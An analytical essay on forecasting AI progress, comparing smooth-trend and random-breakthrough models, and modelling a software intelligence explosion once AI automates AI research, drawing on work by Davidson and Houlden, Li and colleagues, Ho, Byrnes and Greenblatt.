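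### Do new paradigms arrive when old ones stall?

Alexander's essay ends by arguing that laboratories have no reason to risk an unproven paradigm while more compute still improves language models. If scaling stops working, he says, they will spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have, and then progress will resume at the same rate. If he is right, most of this modelling is unnecessary, and the best forecast is a straight extrapolation of current trends, even if language models never reach AGI.

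In a jump process, breakthroughs arrive regardless of how well existing methods are doing. On Alexander's account, the arrival rate λ is close to zero while progress is on trend and rises sharply when progress stalls. Breakthroughs then restore the growth rate without lifting progress above trend, so the 13 percent chance of a 1,000-fold gain by year 3 disappears. The delays are also small, because only the time spent stalled is lost. If growth of 3x a year stalls for six months after every five years of progress, a 1,000-fold gain takes about 6.8 years instead of 6.3.

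This is hard to reconcile with the 25 percent estimate. Under Lindy's law an advance can come at any time, but if laboratories look for new paradigms only after a stall, the chance of an advance within three years depends on the chance of a stall. Alexander isn't contradicting himself, because he uses the Lindy calculation to argue on his opponents' terms, but a forecaster shouldn't put both assumptions into one model.

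The evidence for the claim is mixed. For about a year after GPT-4 no model clearly beat it, and reasoning models followed soon afterwards, roughly when Alexander would expect. But the capabilities index then rose more than twice as fast as before, so this breakthrough did much more than restore the trend. Go programs had also stagnated before AlphaGo, and then the record jumped, while in the airspeed record no successor ever arrived.

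Yudkowsky concluded from almost the same premise that extrapolation gives dates that are too late. The premise doesn't determine how good the replacement will be. Alexander's version assumes that the existing alternatives are about as good as the method they replace, but his essay gives no evidence that they are. A reasonable compromise is to let λ rise during a stall but keep it above zero the rest of the time.

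### Are the extra parameters worth having?

One objection is that λ and the jump sizes are guesses, so a forecaster might as well draw a wider band around the smooth curve. More adjustable numbers also make it easier to reach a date the forecaster already had in mind, as one reader suspected of Bio Anchors. In the worked example, the median can fall almost anywhere between four and sixteen years as λ varies within its 90 percent interval.

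To see what the wider band misses, suppose a smooth model draws its yearly growth rate from a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, centred on 3x, and keeps that rate throughout each simulated run, much as Epoch AI's 2023 forecast did. If the spread is set so that the variance at 6.3 years matches the jump model's, growth rates within one standard deviation of the centre range from 1.6x to 5.5x a year.

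| Model | Median arrival | Chance by year 3 | Chance of falling short at year 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 3x a year exactly | 6.3 years | 0% | 0% |
| Smooth, uncertain growth rate | 6.3 years | 2% | 13% |
| Jumps, λ = 0.204 exactly | 8.2 years | 13% | 3% |
| Jumps, uncertain λ | 8.6 years | 13% | 12% |

The wide band nearly matches the more realistic version of the jump model at the slow end, but it badly understates the chance of early arrival. With an uncertain slope, the standard deviation grows in proportion to time, while with random jumps it grows with the square root of time. If the two models have the same spread at six years, the jump model therefore has a wider spread at two. A forecaster can stretch the upper half of the band to match the 13 percent, but only by working out the jump model first or by guessing the answer.

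For many purposes the band is enough. If improvements are worth 1.2x and come every few months, their sum is close to a normal distribution within a year or two, and the steady term can include them. The same holds for large jumps over a long enough period. With equal jumps the skewness is 1/√(λt), so it falls to 0.3 after about ten expected breakthroughs, which takes almost fifty years at λ = 0.204. Someone who only wants a median date for the middle of the century loses little by leaving jumps out of the simulation. A forecaster can also choose a very broad distribution. Ord, interviewed by Robert Wiblin in July 2026, gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI but could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

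The two models differ most in how a forecast should change with news, which a broad band does not show. Suppose a year passes with no breakthrough and very little progress. If all the uncertainty is about the slope, the flat year is strong evidence of a low growth rate, and every later date in the forecast moves back. In the jump model, a flat year is the usual outcome, and the estimate of λ falls only from 0.19 to 0.18. If a 30x breakthrough comes instead, a forecaster with an uncertain slope expects much faster growth from then on. In the jump model, the level rises 30-fold and the estimate of λ rises to 0.25, but the steady rate does not change.

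## Breakthroughs when AI speeds up research

A simple jump process assumes that breakthroughs, again defined as gains of at least tenfold, arrive at the same average rate however good AI becomes. That is hard to defend once AI systems do the research, because better software then means more and better researchers, who improve the software again. Progress could speed up enormously without extra chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. The speedup could also fade if ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows.

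### More researchers against harder problems

Let S be the level of software and L the amount of research labour. If compute is fixed, the standard growth equation is

dS/dt = k × L^p × S^(1−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent p measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and it is low if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to queue for the same computers. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of k × L^p/S^β, so more labour raises the growth rate and past progress lowers it.

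Human researchers don't multiply when software improves, but AI researchers do. If software that is twice as good lets a laboratory run twice as many of them on the same chips, L is proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(p−β). The returns parameter is

r = p/β

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−β), so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose p is 0.3 and β is 0.25, which makes r 1.2. Each doubling then takes 3.4 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 times the length of the first. Nobody expects infinite progress, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

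Forecasters can estimate r from past data because it is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson's 2023 report gives such an estimate, 1.25 doublings per doubling of spending.

### Davidson and Houlden's smooth explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start their simulation when AI can fully automate AI research. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant from then on. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement helps research just as much. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure.

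Four uncertain inputs determine the result, and each simulated run draws its own values.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns parameter, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to extra labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of r starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8, because efficient training also produces more capable researchers, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pre-training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can't move on to larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software matures. Each step is reasonable, but together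 they leave a lot of room for judgement, and the final figure is close to the threshold.

How much software can still improve is even more of a guess. They estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP of computation in 30 years of learning, while the first AI able to automate research might need 10²⁸ FLOP of training. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency about 10,000-fold. They expect at least another 10,000-fold improvement, partly because people see very little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to their work. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

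The simulation gives a 57 percent chance that AI makes at least three years of progress, at the recent overall pace, within one year, and an 18 percent chance that it makes ten. The simulation assumes that half of recent progress came from compute, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32 percent, though that version also uses more optimistic inputs.

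If every input is set to its median, software doubles about 26 times in the first year, equivalent to 3.2 years of overall progress. Very little of this comes from acceleration, because the pace rises only from 8 times the old rate to about 9.3 times after eight doublings, then declines as the limit gets closer. A constant eightfold speed-up would have produced 32 doublings. In the typical case, most of the gain comes from the one-off speed-up from automating research, and r determines how soon that speed-up fades. Dramatic outcomes require both a high r and a distant limit.

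Davidson and Houlden assume smooth trends. They don't model AI discovering a radically new paradigm, or the current one ceasing to yield progress soon after automation, so they expect to underestimate how likely very fast and very slow outcomes are. They think the most extreme scenario, 30 years of progress in one year, would require either an efficiency gain of 30 orders of magnitude or a major paradigm shift. They consider the paradigm shift more likely, but their equations leave it out.

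### An explosion made of random steps

Li and colleagues keep the feedback but replace continuous progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies capability, A, by 1 + h. Improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^(p−β), so each one tends to make the next arrive sooner if r is above 1.

In this model, randomness has no effect on whether an explosion happens. If r is above 1, capability is certain to become infinite in a finite time, and if r is 1 or less, it never does. This holds for any distribution of improvement sizes, including one with rare giant discoveries, as long as the improvements are positive, independent and drawn from the same distribution.

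Randomness does affect the date. For improvements of equal size, the time until the explosion is

T = (e₀ + e₁/ρ + e₂/ρ² + …)/q₀

Here q₀ is the initial arrival rate, each e is a random wait with an average of 1, and ρ = (1 + h)^(p−β) is the factor by which each improvement speeds up the next. The average of T is 1/(q₀(1 − 1/ρ)), and its standard deviation is √((ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1)) times that average. Larger improvements increase ρ and make the date less predictable.

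For their illustrations, Li and colleagues take central values of 1.40 for p and 1.01 for β from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. These values make r about 1.39. With initial growth equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, the smooth equation gives an explosion at 16.65 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to explosion | 5 to 95 percent range | Chance within a year |
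|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

The smooth model gives a single date for the explosion, and randomness turns that date into a range. The range is narrow enough to ignore if progress comes in tiny steps. Breakthroughs make the explosion later on average, but they also make a very early one much more likely.

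Most of the spread in the date comes from the early waits. With tenfold improvements, the first takes 15 months on average, the second 6 and the third 2.5, so an unusually long first wait can delay everything by years. The date is even less predictable if the improvements also vary in size. With Lomax-distributed sizes, T follows a gamma distribution, and its spread is up to 1.4 times as wide as for equal improvements with the same average date.

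These figures assume a known value of r, but r is uncertain. Li and colleagues fit a distribution to one published range for r, from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. Even if it is, the smooth model has a 15 percent chance of taking more than five years and a 7 percent chance of taking more than ten. The average wait is infinite because an r barely above 1 can delay the explosion almost indefinitely. Uncertainty about r therefore affects the chance of a late explosion more than lumpiness does, though lumpiness can greatly affect the chance of an early one, at least in the slow opening stage.

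Once research is moving fast, even tenfold breakthroughs begin to average out. The 26 doublings in the median run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation equal about eight tenfold improvements. If such improvements arrive at random, averaging eight a year, the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the year might bring anywhere from 2 to 4.4 years of progress instead of exactly 3.2. This rough calculation ignores feedback within the year, but the spread is small compared with the uncertainty about the initial speed-up.

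### How much warning would there be?

In the model with doubling-sized improvements, the expected time until the explosion ends is always 4.2 times the current doubling time, and the standard deviation is always 37 percent of that expected time. As the explosion unfolds, the uncertainty about when it will end shrinks in months but stays the same as a share of the expected time left.

A government that needs a year to put safeguards in place and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time would have to start while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, when it would already be too late to have that chance.

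Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady growth, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. They make the task as easy as they can. The observer sees every improvement, knows the original arrival rate and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next. For small steps, the number of improvements needed is roughly

n ≈ 3.2/ℓ^(2/3)

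where ℓ is the natural logarithm of ρ. Lumpy progress requires fewer observations, but each takes much longer to arrive. With 1 percent improvements, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten. With doublings, nine are enough, but only 1.7 months then remain. With tenfold breakthroughs the observer needs just five, and by the time the fifth arrives the explosion is on average little more than a week away.

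Real observers see model releases and incomplete research records instead of a neat series of improvements. They may also have evidence that the test excludes, such as reports from inside a laboratory. The warning times are therefore more useful for comparing smooth and lumpy progress than for estimating how many days of warning anyone would have.

In a smooth version of the model, capability stays finite at every date if each improvement takes a fixed time, however short, to reach the AI researchers. Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and the same values for p and β, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain in roughly half a year. Physical limits would also prevent infinite growth, as they do in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

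The model omits compute and data and keeps the exponents constant. The size of an improvement, its most important input for the debate about lumpiness, is a free parameter that Li and colleagues could not estimate directly from evidence.

### Were past researchers really that productive?

Estimates of r assume that research effort produced the past gains in software. But if much of the measured progress came from scaling up the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, researchers contributed less than assumed, and the estimates are too high. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would get no further progress from scaling.

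Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this a training-compute bottleneck. He also points to an error in the other direction. Some published estimates of r assume that software efficiency grows 3x a year, but his best guess is 10x, which is about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale and would raise r accordingly. He doesn't know which correction is larger, but considering both has made him think an explosion is less likely.

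According to Ho, existing models don't explicitly treat larger training runs as a source of software progress. Davidson and Houlden's equations don't, but their estimate of r includes a rough correction for it. They lowered r from 3 to 1.7 after comparing two estimates of how quickly the efficiency of image classifiers doubled. Epoch AI's general estimate was every 9 months, while OpenAI researchers, who held the level of performance fixed, found it was every 16 months. In effect, Davidson and Houlden assume that 9/16, or 56 percent, of the measured progress would have happened without larger hardware.

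Keeping all their other adjustments, r is about 2.1 times that share, so r stays above 1 only if the share is at least 48 percent. Forethought's doubling times for language models are 7 months at actual budgets and 13 months at a fixed budget, which give a share of 54 percent and an r of about 1.1. But nearly all of the fixed-budget gain came from the Transformer. Leaving the Transformer out entirely, using the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, lowers the share to 28 percent and r to about 0.6.

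I don't think it's right to leave the Transformer out entirely, since researchers did discover it and may discover something comparable. But the calculation shows how much a parameter that is supposed to describe smooth progress can depend on one event. Whether r is above 1 may depend on whether the Transformer was a typical result of research effort or a lucky discovery.

The bottleneck is weaker if progress comes mostly from data. Automated researchers might write better training problems and build better practice environments without larger training runs, although good data could depend on scale too. They might also find new methods that work much better at existing budgets. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, because otherwise human researchers would have found them, but he admits that this is weak evidence about what a vast number of excellent AI researchers could do. He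 estimates about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. That equals five years of recent overall progress, which has a probability somewhere between 18 and 57 percent in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

Faster research could also directly raise the rate of breakthroughs. Counting the Transformer and reasoning models gives an estimated rate of 0.19 breakthroughs a year, or a 17 percent chance of at least one in a given year. If automation doubles that rate, the chance rises to 32 percent, and if it multiplies the rate by eight, to 78 percent. The eightfold figure is Davidson and Houlden's median for software progress in general. Breakthroughs might speed up less, because ideas that show their value only in enormous training runs would still have to wait for chips.

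### Could a new paradigm arrive all at once?

Byrnes expects a sudden leap that doesn't depend on this feedback. In 2025 he argued that superintelligence will come from a very different kind of AI, closer to the human brain's learning algorithm, and that language models will never reach it. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and he thinks its core is fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train and run a human-level system of this kind.

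Byrnes expects the new paradigm to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but a brain-like system would have to develop its own understanding, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games without human examples. He thinks that by the time it did anything language models couldn't, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would remain before superintelligence. The transition would take two years at most and could happen within a single training run.

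The usual objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found such an algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare but points out that some simple and valuable inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, came surprisingly late. He also argues that a slow transition needs a specific bottleneck that would let the new system make impressive progress but keep it from superintelligence for years, and he can't think of one.

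Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that efficiency would be the bottleneck. The first working version would run on huge computing clusters and would probably be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. If efficiency improved 10x a year, closing that gap would take three years, or less than five months if research ran eight times as fast.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early versions of the new method with language models, or to train those early versions partly on human examples. The combination would be useful before the new method could compete by itself, so progress would continue along the existing trend, perhaps more steeply. He notes that Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability and did fairly well along the way with imitation and human rules of thumb. He expects the transition to take about six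 months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, and says this doesn't depend much on whether language models reach superintelligence.

Byrnes doubts that the combination would work. He thinks imitation would hinder a system that has to learn by understanding, and that a hybrid would probably be no better than a language model. His prediction applies only once a system clearly surpasses language models, so years of mediocre hybrids wouldn't count against it.

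For a forecaster, the disagreement is whether effective compute can describe a new paradigm at all. In Greenblatt's view, a new paradigm is a level jump or a slope change that developers spread over many months, and a model with random jumps can represent it reasonably well. Byrnes thinks a new paradigm makes the old scaling curves irrelevant, and that neither r nor the past rate of software progress helps much in predicting what follows.

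Recent history supports Greenblatt's view better than Byrnes's. Developers added reasoning training, a substantial new method, to existing language models, which produced a modest jump and then a steeper trend. But reasoning training was easy to combine with those models because it trains the same networks. Nobody has yet built a competitive AI system from the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind, so there is no direct test of whether that algorithm would combine as easily.
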